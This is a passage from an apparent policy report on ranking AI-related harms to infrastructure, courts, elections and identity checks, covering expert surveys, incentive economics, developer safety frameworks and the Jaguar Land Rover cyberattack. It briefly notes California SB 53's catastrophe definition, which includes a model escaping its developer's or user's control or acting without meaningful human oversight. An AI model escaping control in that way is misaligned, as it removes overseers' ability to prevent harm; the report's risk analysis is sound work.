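Courts also have to deal with false information, often from people who don't know it is false. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that a public database listed 574 US cases with AI-generated errors in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. In a separate analysis of 3,609 errors, 53 per cent were citations of cases that do not exist. These counts include only errors that somebody caught. If a judge relied on an invented case without noticing, the error would do more harm but would not be counted.

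### Bodies that cannot close the door

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions, many of them written by AI, and temporarily stopped accepting new ones. Shah and Levy use the example to show that courts cannot do the same, since they generally have to accept any case that meets the rules.

UK councils and MPs' offices are also struggling with long AI-written complaints, including one of about 200 pages, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone’s got a free lawyer’*. Some organisations are considering word limits or forms with fixed questions. Australian courts have mostly started with guidance on using AI responsibly, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. However, one tribunal ordered a worker to pay A$1,230 in costs after he relied on AI-generated arguments for a hopeless claim.

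Each of these measures can also discourage someone with a good case. A word limit hurts a tenant with a complicated dispute, and the risk of paying costs frightens poor people more than rich ones. In October 2026, a judge on British Columbia's appeal court said AI had raised problems of access to justice (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). If courts respond to an attack by making it harder for everyone to file, the damage continues after the backlog is gone.

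The number of public comments can also be misleading. In June 2025, the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten. GovTech reports that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The board rejected the plan seven to five, and the *Los Angeles Times* concluded that the comments had almost certainly influenced the decision, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

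The authority later contacted about 175 of the apparent senders to ask whether they had written to it. Planning Magazine reports that only five replied, and three of them said they had not. Even if those five were typical, the share of comments that were unauthorised could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The authority also did not establish that AI wrote the comments. But the vote would have been tied if one board member had switched sides, so it matters whether members thought they were hearing from 20,000 residents or from one campaign.

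In this case, the number of messages was the misleading information. Hiring more staff to read the messages would not have solved the problem unless the staff could also check who had sent them. The authority is considering a system that would require commenters to prove they are human.

### Confirming who someone is

Verifying who submits public comments would make the comment process depend on identity checking, as bank transfers, benefit payments and voter registers already do. A failure in identity checking could therefore disrupt several other functions.

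AI makes some common checks, such as recognizing a voice, unreliable. The World Internet Conference reports that since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials. The attackers try to build trust and then obtain money, sensitive information or access to accounts. These records show that the method is in use, but not how often it works. There seems to be no good public figure for 2025 or 2026 that counts losses to AI impersonation separately from losses to ordinary fraud.

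Fraud losses would also be only part of the harm, because identity checks wrongly refuse some genuine applicants. In a hypothetical benefit scheme, 10,000 of the 1 million applicants are impostors. The identity check stops 90 per cent of the impostors and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the genuine applicants, so 1,000 impostors get paid and 19,800 people entitled to the money do not. If better forgeries let 5,000 impostors through, officials might tighten the check until only 1,000 get through again. If the stricter check wrongly refuses 5 per cent of genuine applicants, fraud losses would return to their earlier level, but 49,500 entitled people would go unpaid, nearly 30,000 more than before.

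Recovery time depends on what the attacker has copied. A bank can replace a stolen card in days, but it can't replace a customer's voice. It has to stop relying on voices and give customers another way to prove who they are, one that also works for people without a smartphone or a passport.

### One scale or several?

The main argument for a combined scale is that governments have only one budget. A finance minister may have to choose between spare power transformers and more court clerks, which means comparing the harms each would prevent, even if nobody writes the comparison down. Ranking institutional harms separately may also put them at a disadvantage, because an election office can only warn of harm, without the dollar figure a power company can give for its losses.

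But a combined scale needs an exchange rate between very different losses. Suppose a forgery forces a country to cancel an election, and 10 million people wait six months for a valid vote. The Spanish blackout did an estimated $3.7 billion of damage, based on FEMA's daily rate. If a lost vote is worth $10 per person, the cancelled election does $100 million of damage and ranks far below the blackout. At $500, it does $5 billion and ranks above it. The order changes at $370, and an analyst can't use a market or an experiment to determine whether a lost vote is worth more or less than that.

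Governments also have an interest in how these harms are ranked. A minister who expects to lose the next election, or who dislikes a newspaper that investigates the government, could move the protection of elections or newspapers down the list by changing one weight. The same change would be easier to notice on a separate scale for institutions, where elections and newspapers would not be ranked against power stations.

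The World Internet Conference report tries to compare different kinds of harm qualitatively, by how widely they could spread, how long they could last, whether anyone could reverse them and how urgently they need a response. These criteria distinguish a local fraud, which needs a quick response, from slow damage to education, which needs years of monitoring. But the report sets no numerical thresholds, so readers can't use it to decide whether a disputed election should rank above a week without water.

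Separate physical, economic and institutional scales are better for ranking, for the same reasons that deaths, money and lost rights have separate columns. The institutional scale would record how many people went without a valid vote, decision or proof of identity, for how long, and whether anyone could put it right. One event can appear on all three scales, as long as analysts count each loss only once. If an election has to be rerun, for example, they would record the cost on the economic scale and the months without a valid result on the institutional scale.

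When ministers have to choose between items measured on different scales, analysts can give them the break-even figure and ask whether a valid vote is worth more than $370 to each person.

On the institutional scale, elections rank high because one failure can affect a whole country for years. Identity checking also ranks high because many other functions depend on it. An ordinary court backlog ranks lower because it affects fewer people and staff can eventually clear it. But when a court wrongly takes away someone's home or children, the harm may be irreversible. Public information cannot be placed on the scale until someone measures how long distrust lasts. Evidence that AI has changed election results is weak, but this concerns the likelihood of harm, so it does not lower the rank of elections. The weak evidence is still a good reason to spend first on measures such as checkable ballots,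 which would also help after an ordinary counting error.

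## What do expert surveys and official assessments rank highest, and how reliable are they?

Researchers and governments have also asked experts where AI could do the most harm. In the largest such survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors. The infrastructure comparison above, by contrast, ranked electricity high whether it gave the most weight to deaths, money or duration. Much of this difference comes from what the survey asked.

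### A survey in three rounds

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

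For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | A local power cut |
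| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | A power cut across one city |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities lose power |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Several countries lose power |

The Iberian blackout shows how hard this scale is to apply. Two countries lost power, which matches the example for level 5. Cost estimates range from under €400 million to €4.5 billion, which suggests level 4, and officials counted eight deaths, which suggests level 3. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas of harm, and that a $50 billion loss falls in a gap between levels 4 and 5. Two experts who both gave a catastrophe a 20 per cent chance may therefore have had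 very different events in mind.

Five risks came out almost level when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take no new precautions against AI.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
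| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The category "weapons and cyberattacks" is the closest to the misuse of AI against infrastructure. The experts thought pragmatic, cost-effective precautions would cut its chance of catastrophe to 12 per cent. When each expert picked their three greatest concerns, 26.8 per cent included this category, more than any other.

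The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent or more. But Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures like this, because the catastrophes are probably related and the experts were never asked about the combined chance.

Even the separate figures may be too high. The panel's experts specialised in AI risk rather than forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may also worry about them more than other experts.

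Another problem appears in the written comments, where one participant used $20 billion a year as the threshold for catastrophe, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and concluded that AI scams had already passed it. Five years of scams may cost as much as one enormous power failure, but a government would need to spend on different things to prevent each.

### How the sectors scored

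The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Saeri and colleagues present the full results as a colour-coded chart and discuss only some of the scores in the text. The sectors are also broader than the systems discussed so far.

| System | Sector in the survey | What else the sector includes | What the paper's text reports |
|---|---|---|---|
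| Electricity and water | Trade, transportation and utilities | Shops, warehouses, transport | No score |
| Phone networks and data processing | Information | Publishing, film, broadcasting | 4 to 5 for disinformation and loss of privacy |
| Payments | Finance and insurance | Insurers, investment firms | Similarly high for fraud, flaws in AI security and AI failures |
| Hospitals | Health care and social assistance | Childcare, counselling | 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI |
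| Farming | Agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing | Mines, building firms, factories | 2 to 3 |
| Courts | Public administration | Police, fire services, local councils | No score |
| Armed forces | National security | Military police | 4 to 5 for dangerous capabilities, and for weapons and cyberattacks |

A government could not use these scores to choose between a power grid and a chain of shops, because both are in the same sector. The high score for information is also ambiguous. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, links that sector's risks to the flow of content and data, including false information, loss of privacy and manipulation. These risks apply more to newspapers and social media than to phone masts.

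The overall sector ranking uses a weighted average across 24 risks, only three of which are classed as malicious use. The others include discrimination, job losses and data centres' energy use. Suppose a waterworks scores 5 for weapons and cyberattacks and 2 for every other risk, while a publisher scores 3 for every risk. With equal weights, the waterworks averages about 2.1 and ranks below the publisher, even though it is far more vulnerable to the one risk that could cut off a town's water.

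### Does a vulnerable sector have to use AI?

The experts rated the vulnerability of people and organisations partly on exposure, which the study defined as how far their people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI. A waterworks that runs on 20-year-old controllers and uses no AI would have little exposure by this definition, though someone could still use AI to attack it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, gives this definition for actors but no separate one for sectors, so it is unclear whether the experts applied it to sectors too. Some probably did. The summary describes the low-scoring sectors as having "lower AI penetration", and one participant wrote that the most vulnerable sectors were those where AI was deeply embedded in critical decisions.

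Other participants considered who might be attacked. One argued that accommodation, food and other services should be rated higher because the sector includes charities and other civic groups, and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. The average rating may therefore combine answers to different questions.

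If enough experts did rate sectors by how much AI they use, the survey understates the danger to systems that use little of it. Slattery told Burnham that most modern infrastructure depends on software, which gives attackers with AI many targets. By that reasoning, a utility can be highly vulnerable without using any AI.

A rating based on AI use would also change for reasons unrelated to attackers. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* reports that infrastructure operators are seeking to integrate new AI systems across their businesses. Doing so would raise their exposure even if attackers had learned nothing new and a failure would do no more harm than before.

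### Who the experts think should act

The experts in the survey also rated seven kinds of actor on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. AI users and other people affected by AI decisions scored 4 to 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk, but at most moderately for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 to 5 for responsibility and typically 3 to 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. The actors with the most responsibility are therefore mostly not the most vulnerable. The next section covers the economic causes of this gap.

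None of the survey's seven categories is specifically for system owners. A water company that uses AI to schedule its pumps would count as a deployer or user of AI. If it used no AI and someone attacked it with AI, the closest category would be "affected stakeholder", which also covers its customers, even though the company can buy a spare pump and they can't. The survey therefore supports giving developers more responsibility than the public, but it doesn't show how to divide responsibility between developers and owners.

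Saeri and colleagues point out that better evidence could resolve many disagreements about vulnerability, while disagreements about responsibility depend largely on values. For example, one participant gave regulators little responsibility for AI-enabled fraud, comparing them to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes that come before them.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the 188 authors work there. The connection is relevant because finance came out as one of the most vulnerable sectors. The paper states that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. The data are public, so anyone can recalculate the results.

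### The US sector assessments

In 2023, President Biden ordered the lead agencies for each sector to assess the risks of AI and report within 90 days. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results.

All the agencies had identified ways their sectors might use AI, but none had fully evaluated the level of risk, which for the GAO meant measuring both the size and likelihood of the harm. Even a careful estimate of the size of the harm alone would have failed this test, though it could still have supported a ranking by severity. The agencies had not fully matched protections to risks either, so officials could not use the assessments to decide which protections to fund first.

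Agencies blamed the short deadline, among other things, and the GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had given them incomplete guidance. The department issued a better template in August 2024, but even that did not fully cover likelihood. The GAO recommended filling the remaining gaps, and the department agreed.

The order also required new assessments at least once a year. It is unclear whether the agencies have done any since the order was revoked, and the original assessments do not seem to be public. We can therefore learn from the review how complete the originals were, but not which sector faces the greatest danger.

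### The AI Security Institute's priorities

AISI also has a team that studies how society can withstand harm from AI in everyday use. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* names its four starting priorities:

- overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as managing power grids, supply chains or phone networks;
- emotional dependence on AI companions, especially among young and vulnerable people;
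- fraud and other crime;
- instability in the financial system as AI agents make more interconnected decisions.

Of the four, only fraud and crime is mainly about deliberate misuse. Someone could exploit the other three, but they could also cause harm by accident. For example, an operator who trusts a wrong AI recommendation could cause a power cut.

The team chose risks that current or near-term frontier AI makes possible, that could cause serious harm, and that it believed it could monitor and reduce. The last condition makes sense for a research team, but it can exclude a severe harm that is hard to measure. For example, AI's effect on public information is on AISI's wider list of things to monitor but is not among the four priorities.

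The list does not rank the four against each other. It also omits cyberattacks on power or water, but that does not mean AISI considers them unimportant, since it separately tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### Why the rankings disagree

An older kind of expert panel ranked utilities first. Security Magazine's *The Most Critical Industries in the World* describes a ranking by experts whom Vertiv convened. Vertiv sells power and cooling equipment for data centres and other critical sites. The experts scored industries on 15 criteria covering the effects of an outage in their critical systems. Electricity, gas, nuclear power and water treatment came first as a group, followed by rail and air transport, telecommunications, oil and gas production, and cloud computing. Finance was not in the top five.

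Vertiv has a commercial interest in persuading people that outages are serious, and its panel may have given too little weight to cases such as a bank that stays open but has wrong balances. Even so, Vertiv's question came closer to an assessment that starts from consequences than the question about AI risks did.

| Assessment | What it asked | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | How vulnerable is each sector to 24 AI risks? | Information, finance and national security |
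| US agencies | What risks does AI bring to each sector? | No ranking across sectors |
| AISI | Which serious harms from AI in use can the team track and reduce? | Four priorities in no order |
| Vertiv's panel | What harm follows if an industry's critical systems are unavailable? | Utilities |

The choice of experts probably matters too. About 45 per cent of the participants in the AI risk survey worked at universities and 5 per cent in government. The survey did not record how many had run a power grid or a waterworks. *The Human Factor* (Weir, Loureiro-Koechlin and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller Delphi study on emerging computing technologies in general, with 22 UK specialists in software, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. It proposes adding internet services to the UK's critical infrastructure sectors, but a panel of water engineers might have proposed something else.

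Sector averages that large firms dominate may also make a sector look safer than it is, because they can hide small but important providers. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry association, writes that community banks, rural health providers and mid-sized utilities face the same attackers as large firms but have a fraction of the staff and money. Some of these small organisations perform nationally important functions.

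### Checking a ranking against events

Experts can agree and still be wrong. In a Delphi study, anonymity reduces the pressure to follow a famous colleague, but participants still see what most of the others chose. The survey also gives two definitions of consensus. In the methods section, a vulnerability score counts as a consensus only if more than 60 per cent of experts chose the middle value and at least 90 per cent were within one point of it. In the supplement, the first threshold is 50 per cent.

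A better test is to compare predictions with what happens. Storms and faulty updates cause outages every year, so analysts do not have to wait for an AI attack to check their predictions of harm, cascades and recovery time. They would need to record a range for each prediction in advance. For example, card spending fell by 55 per cent during a blackout in Spain, so a predicted fall of 40 to 60 per cent would have been correct. If analysts are 80 per cent sure of each range, about eight in ten outcomes should fall within the ranges.

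A test of the ranking should measure the harm each failure does, not the number of failures. If a government protects the top-ranked system and that system never fails, the ranking may still have been right, because the protection may have worked.

Analysts can also test a method on past events, using only documents that existed at the time. For instance, they could check whether it would have identified Change Healthcare as critical in 2023. The test would need to include companies whose outages did little harm, because otherwise a method that classified every company as critical would pass.

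Exercises are most useful for checking recovery times. Suppose a waterworks that serves 100,000 people expects to restore supply by hand in six hours but takes 14 in a drill. At FEMA's daily rate for drinking water, the estimated loss rises from about $3.5 million to about $8.1 million. The loss from a real attack could be higher, since staff usually know when a drill is coming and nobody is attacking the backup equipment during it.

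Near misses can show how close a system came to failing. If a float switch stops a tank from overflowing after the computer has failed, customers notice nothing, but the owner learns how much depended on one cheap part. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses for decades, and pilots who report them get some protection from penalties. Records for AI are much less complete. According to a presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. A sector with many recorded incidents may therefore just be better at reporting them.

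Predictions about rare catastrophes are the hardest to check. The Delphi panel estimated a 21 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030. If another panel estimated 2 per cent and no catastrophe happened, the result would favour the second panel only slightly, because it had given that outcome a 98 per cent chance and the Delphi panel had given it 79 per cent. Researchers could learn more by also asking for yearly forecasts of more common events, such as how many hospitals cancel operations because of a cyberattack, although people who forecast these well may still misjudge rare catastrophes.

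None of the four assessments seems to have gone through such tests. Until one does, their results are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for dividing up a budget.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Outsiders can test a ranking only if they can see enough of it. If it is published, an engineer can point out that a supposedly irreplaceable pump has a substitute, or a town can ask why it was left off. But a list of the most damaging failures, with locations, repair times and missing spare parts, would also save an attacker months of work.

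Results for whole sectors are safe to publish because they are too general to help attackers much, but this also limits their use to defenders. A bank's security manager, for example, learns little from reading that finance is more vulnerable than farming.

AI makes secrecy less effective for facts that are already public but scattered, since a model can quickly gather them from planning documents, company reports and job adverts. Secrecy still helps because a finished assessment also includes facts that only the owner knows, such as which part has no spare, and because experts have already checked which details matter.

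A reasonable compromise is to publish the functions, criteria, weights and a record of how earlier predictions turned out. Facility names, detailed dependency maps and specific weaknesses would go only to owners, emergency planners and independent reviewers with security clearance. People could then debate whether duration deserves more weight than area without seeing information that would help an attacker choose a target.

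Independent reviewers can be effective even when the list stays secret. Congressional auditors reported in 2022 that officials found the classified list of priority assets of little use, and they did so without revealing its contents. But the auditors could not replace everyone who might spot a mistake, especially staff at small utilities who have no clearance and may not know that their plant is on a list.

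Software researchers often handle a similar problem by giving a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A utility can wait more than a year for a transformer, so a fixed deadline could expose a weakness long before anyone could repair it. But without a deadline, an owner could put off the repair indefinitely without the public knowing. A regulator could prevent this by tracking every repair in private and publishing only the number that are overdue.

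## How do the incentives of system owners and AI developers differ?

An owner who puts off a repair may be making a sound business decision. If a waterworks fails, the company loses some income and pays for the repair, but the people without water suffer most of the harm. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an external cost. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, warns that external costs can make it rational for companies to spend less on cybersecurity than would be best for society. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how much to spend on preventing misuse.

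### An outage that neither side pays to prevent

In this invented example, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone uses a frontier AI model to shut down a regional service. The outage would cost society $1,000 million. The service's owner would bear $50 million of that in repairs and lost sales, the AI developer would bear $20 million in lost customers and legal fees, and everyone else would bear the remaining $930 million.

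A system's owner can pay to harden it, which means changing it so that failures are less likely, smaller or shorter. An AI developer can pay for safeguards on its model.

| | Owner hardens the system | Developer adds safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $20 million | $10 million |
| Yearly chance of an outage | Falls from 10% to 4% | Falls from 10% to 7% |
| Expected saving for whoever pays | $3 million | $0.6 million |
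| Expected saving for society | $60 million | $30 million |

The owner would be $17 million a year worse off if it hardened the system, and the developer would be $9.4 million worse off if it added safeguards, so neither acts. Society therefore still faces an expected loss of $100 million a year.

If the owner and the developer both acted and their effects multiplied, the chance would fall to 10% × 0.4 × 0.7, or 2.8 per cent. Each measure would still save society more than it cost. Adding safeguards to a hardened system would save $12 million a year for $10 million, and hardening a system after the developer had added safeguards would save $42 million for $20 million.

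The safeguards only just pass this test. The effects of safeguards and hardening multiply only if the safeguards stop the same share of the attacks that hardening misses as of those it blocks. If the safeguards mostly stop unskilled attackers whom hardening would have kept out anyway, the chance might fall only to 3.5 per cent, and the safeguards would cost $10 million but save $5 million. However, the example charges their whole cost to one service, whereas real safeguards would protect thousands of services at once. Hardening might also prevent outages from storms.

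Each side would also prefer that the other act first, because one side's protections leave less risk for the other to remove. Hardening the system pays off for the owner only if the owner bears at least $333 million of the outage's cost ($20 million ÷ 0.06). That threshold rises to $476 million once the developer has added safeguards. The developer's threshold for adding safeguards rises from $333 million to $833 million once the owner has hardened the system.

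### What each side knows and controls

| | System owner | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Earns | Customers' payments, or taxes if it is a public body | Subscriptions and fees for the use of its models |
| Pays for | Equipment, staff and repairs | Computing, research and testing, plus sales lost when safeguards block legitimate users |
| Knows | What a failure would do and how long repairs take | What its next model can do and how people misuse its current ones |
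| Controls | Spare parts, backups and manual operation | Safeguards, monitoring, release dates and access |

The example gave the owner and the developer the same percentages, but estimating them requires knowledge of both the system and the AI model. An owner may know that a replacement pump takes five months to arrive, but not that a model due next month can find flaws in the pump's controller. The developer may know about the model but not that the pump supplies the region's only large hospital. If the owner estimated the yearly chance of an outage at 2 per cent instead of 10, it would expect hardening to save it only $0.6 million.

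System owners and AI developers both have reasons to withhold what they know. A developer doesn't want competitors to learn about an unreleased model, and an owner doesn't want attackers to learn which failure would do the most damage.

Owners also differ from one another. A private company that competes for customers can lose them after an outage, but before one, customers can seldom tell which company is more secure, and a rival that skips the hardening can charge less. Shareholders also can't lose more than the company is worth, however much harm an outage does. If the company is worth $300 million, that is less than the $333 million loss at which hardening starts to pay, so it would not choose hardening even if a court could take everything it had.

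A price-regulated utility has less to fear from a bad reputation because its customers usually cannot leave. Its decision on hardening depends mostly on the regulator. Shareholders pay the $20 million unless the regulator lets the utility recover it through bills, which would add $20 a year for each of a million households. Many regulators also let utilities earn a return on equipment but not on wages, so a utility may prefer to build a new control centre rather than train staff to run the plant by hand, even if the training would shorten an outage more.

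A town that runs its own waterworks has no shareholders, and its officials may care a great deal about residents who lose their water. But a waterworks with a budget of $15 million a year can't spend $20 million on hardening its systems. Clinton writes that for smaller firms and poorly funded infrastructure operators the gap is "about capital, not will". His industry association has an interest in this explanation because it is asking for grants and tax incentives, but the explanation fits small public utilities well. Fining them could even make their security worse, because the fine would come out of the same budget as the repairs.

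### How much should a company spend on its own protection?

Even an owner with plenty of money should stop spending at some point. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out where that point is for a company protecting a set of information, such as its customer records. In their model, each extra dollar of security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but by less than the dollar before. The company should stop when one more dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss. It therefore chooses the spending, z, that gives the largest net benefit:

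Net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, S is that chance after the company spends an extra z, and L is the company's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The expected loss without extra spending is vL.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formulas for S, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37 per cent of the expected loss and is often much less. The owner in the example has an expected loss of $5 million a year, so it should spend at most about $1.8 million. For society's expected loss of $100 million, the limit would be about $37 million.

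One of the two families includes a formula that divides the original chance of an outage by 1 + az, where z is the amount spent, in millions of dollars, and a measures how well the spending works. If a is 0.075, spending $20 million cuts the chance from 10 per cent to 4, as in the example. The owner's first dollar would prevent only about 38 cents of its own losses, so it should spend nothing. If it had to bear the full $1,000 million loss, it should spend about $23 million a year. It should start spending once its share of the loss passes $133 million. This threshold is lower than the earlier $333 million because the owner can now buy a little hardening, starting with the most effective measures, rather than choosing between $20 million and nothing.

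The 37 per cent limit depends on those two families of formulas, and on the assumption that the company already has basic security and can add to it in small amounts. A waterworks that has to replace a whole control system can't add security in small amounts. Other researchers have found that if one of the assumptions is relaxed, the best amount to spend can approach 100 per cent of the expected loss. But for the owner in the example, even 100 per cent would be $5 million, a quarter of the cost of hardening.

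Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company is indifferent between a small chance of a large loss and a certain loss of the same expected size. They say this assumption is unrealistic for catastrophes, and they do not intend the model for national or public assets. A government therefore shouldn't use the $23 million as a target. The figure only shows how much the model's result changes when the same decision-maker bears the whole loss.

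Another of their results is worrying for old infrastructure. In the second family of formulas, the most vulnerable systems are so expensive to protect that the company does best to spend nothing more on them. In one numerical example, extra spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10 and 70 per cent. An owner could apply the same reasoning to its oldest controllers and spend the money elsewhere, although the town might gain more from replacing them.

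### When one company's safety depends on another's

The Gordon-Loeb model treats each company in isolation, but an attacker may reach a utility through a contractor's computers. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied this kind of problem using airline baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag that another airline failed to screen. In 1988 a bomb in a suitcase checked in at Malta passed through Frankfurt to London, where staff loaded it onto Pan Am flight 103 without inspecting it.

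Their simplest example has two identical airlines. Screening costs each airline $185, and an explosion costs it $1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20 per cent chance of an explosion from one of its own bags. Each airline also faces a 10 per cent chance of an explosion from a transferred bag if the other does not screen. The probabilities are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. The table gives the expected cost to the first airline.

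| | Second airline screens | Second airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| First airline screens | $185 | $285 |
| First airline does not screen | $200 | $280 |

The bottom right figure is $280 rather than $300 because the model counts two explosions as no worse than one. If the second airline screens its bags, the first saves $15 by screening too. If the second doesn't, the first saves $5 by not screening, since it would pay for screening and still face the risk from transferred bags. So either both airlines end up screening or neither does. Each is $95 better off when both screen than when neither does, but an airline has no reason to screen if it expects the other not to.

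Computer networks can make this worse, because one infected computer can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same probabilities and losses, a company with one unprotected partner would pay up to $180 to protect itself. With ten, it would pay only about $70, and the amount approaches zero as the number of unprotected partners grows.

Kunreuther and Heal assume that the airlines know all the risks, that screening removes the whole risk from an airline's own bags, and that nobody can check a transferred bag in time. The last assumption doesn't always hold in practice. The Israeli airline El Al screened bags from other airlines, and a utility can likewise restrict what a contractor's computers can reach. The model also keeps the probabilities fixed, so its attackers don't move on to an easier target.

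Protection by others can also weaken the incentive to protect a system. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of vaccination, where a person has little reason to get vaccinated if everyone else already is. The owner and the developer in the first example are in this position, because each one's protective measure leaves less harm for the other's to prevent.

Competing AI developers may be more like the airlines. If one developer adds safeguards and a rival offers an equally capable model without them, attackers can switch to the rival's model. The first developer's safeguards would still protect its own reputation but do little for the town whose water stops. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) describes how to find the smallest group whose investment would lead everyone else to invest. For frontier AI that group might be small, since only a few companies train the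 most capable models, but it would have to include any company that lets people download a comparable model.

### Outages between two sets of rules

AI developers' written policies focus on disasters much larger than most outages. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first policy of this kind, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to cyberattacks that cause harm on a severe scale but gives no figure.

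California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much lower bar. It requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who steers a model through every step of an attack might therefore do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition. Courts do not seem to have decided how much steering counts as oversight.

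Owners' service targets mostly concern smaller and more frequent failures. In Great Britain, an electricity distributor usually owes customers a fixed payment if an ordinary fault leaves them without power for more than 12 hours. Many US states judge utilities by the average number of minutes customers spend without power, but let them leave out "major event days", when outages are unusually large. A utility can meet such a target by trimming trees near its lines, without preparing for a blackout that happens once in 20 years. US law requires water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including deliberate attacks, and write emergency plans, but it sets no deadline for restoring water after an outage.

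The next table applies the two definitions of harm to one invented outage and two real failures, as if an AI model had caused them.

| Failure | Harm | OpenAI's definition | Amount of harm required by SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented outage | $1,000 million | Far below | Not met, because the harm has to exceed $1 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion, mostly lost production | Far below | Doubtful, because lost production may not count as lost property |
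| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Eight deaths by the official count; 167 extra deaths in Spain by one estimate | Far below | Not met by the official count of deaths, met by the estimate |

All three failures would also fall far outside an ordinary service target. British financial rules come closer to covering this middle ground. Since March 2025, banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to each important service within a limit, even in a severe but plausible scenario. Each bank sets its own limits, but it has to consider harm to customers and the financial system as well as to itself.

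Developers do try to prevent harm below their thresholds. They close the accounts of ordinary fraudsters, and a safeguard against an attack on a national grid would probably also block an attack on a single town's grid. The thresholds matter most when a developer decides whether a new ability is dangerous enough to delay a release. An ability that could cause many $1 billion outages, but no single enormous one, might not meet OpenAI's definition.

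### Who paid for the Jaguar Land Rover attack?

In late August 2025, hackers broke into the computers of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker. JLR shut down its systems, and its UK factories made no cars for about five weeks. No published account seems to blame AI, but the incident is unusually good evidence of who pays when an attack shuts down one company.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that classifies cyber incidents by the financial damage they do, estimated that the cyber attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost UK organisations £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). It put JLR's losses at £108 million for each week without production. More than 5,000 organisations lost money. According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, JLR bore over half of the total, so the other organisations lost up to about £900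 million.

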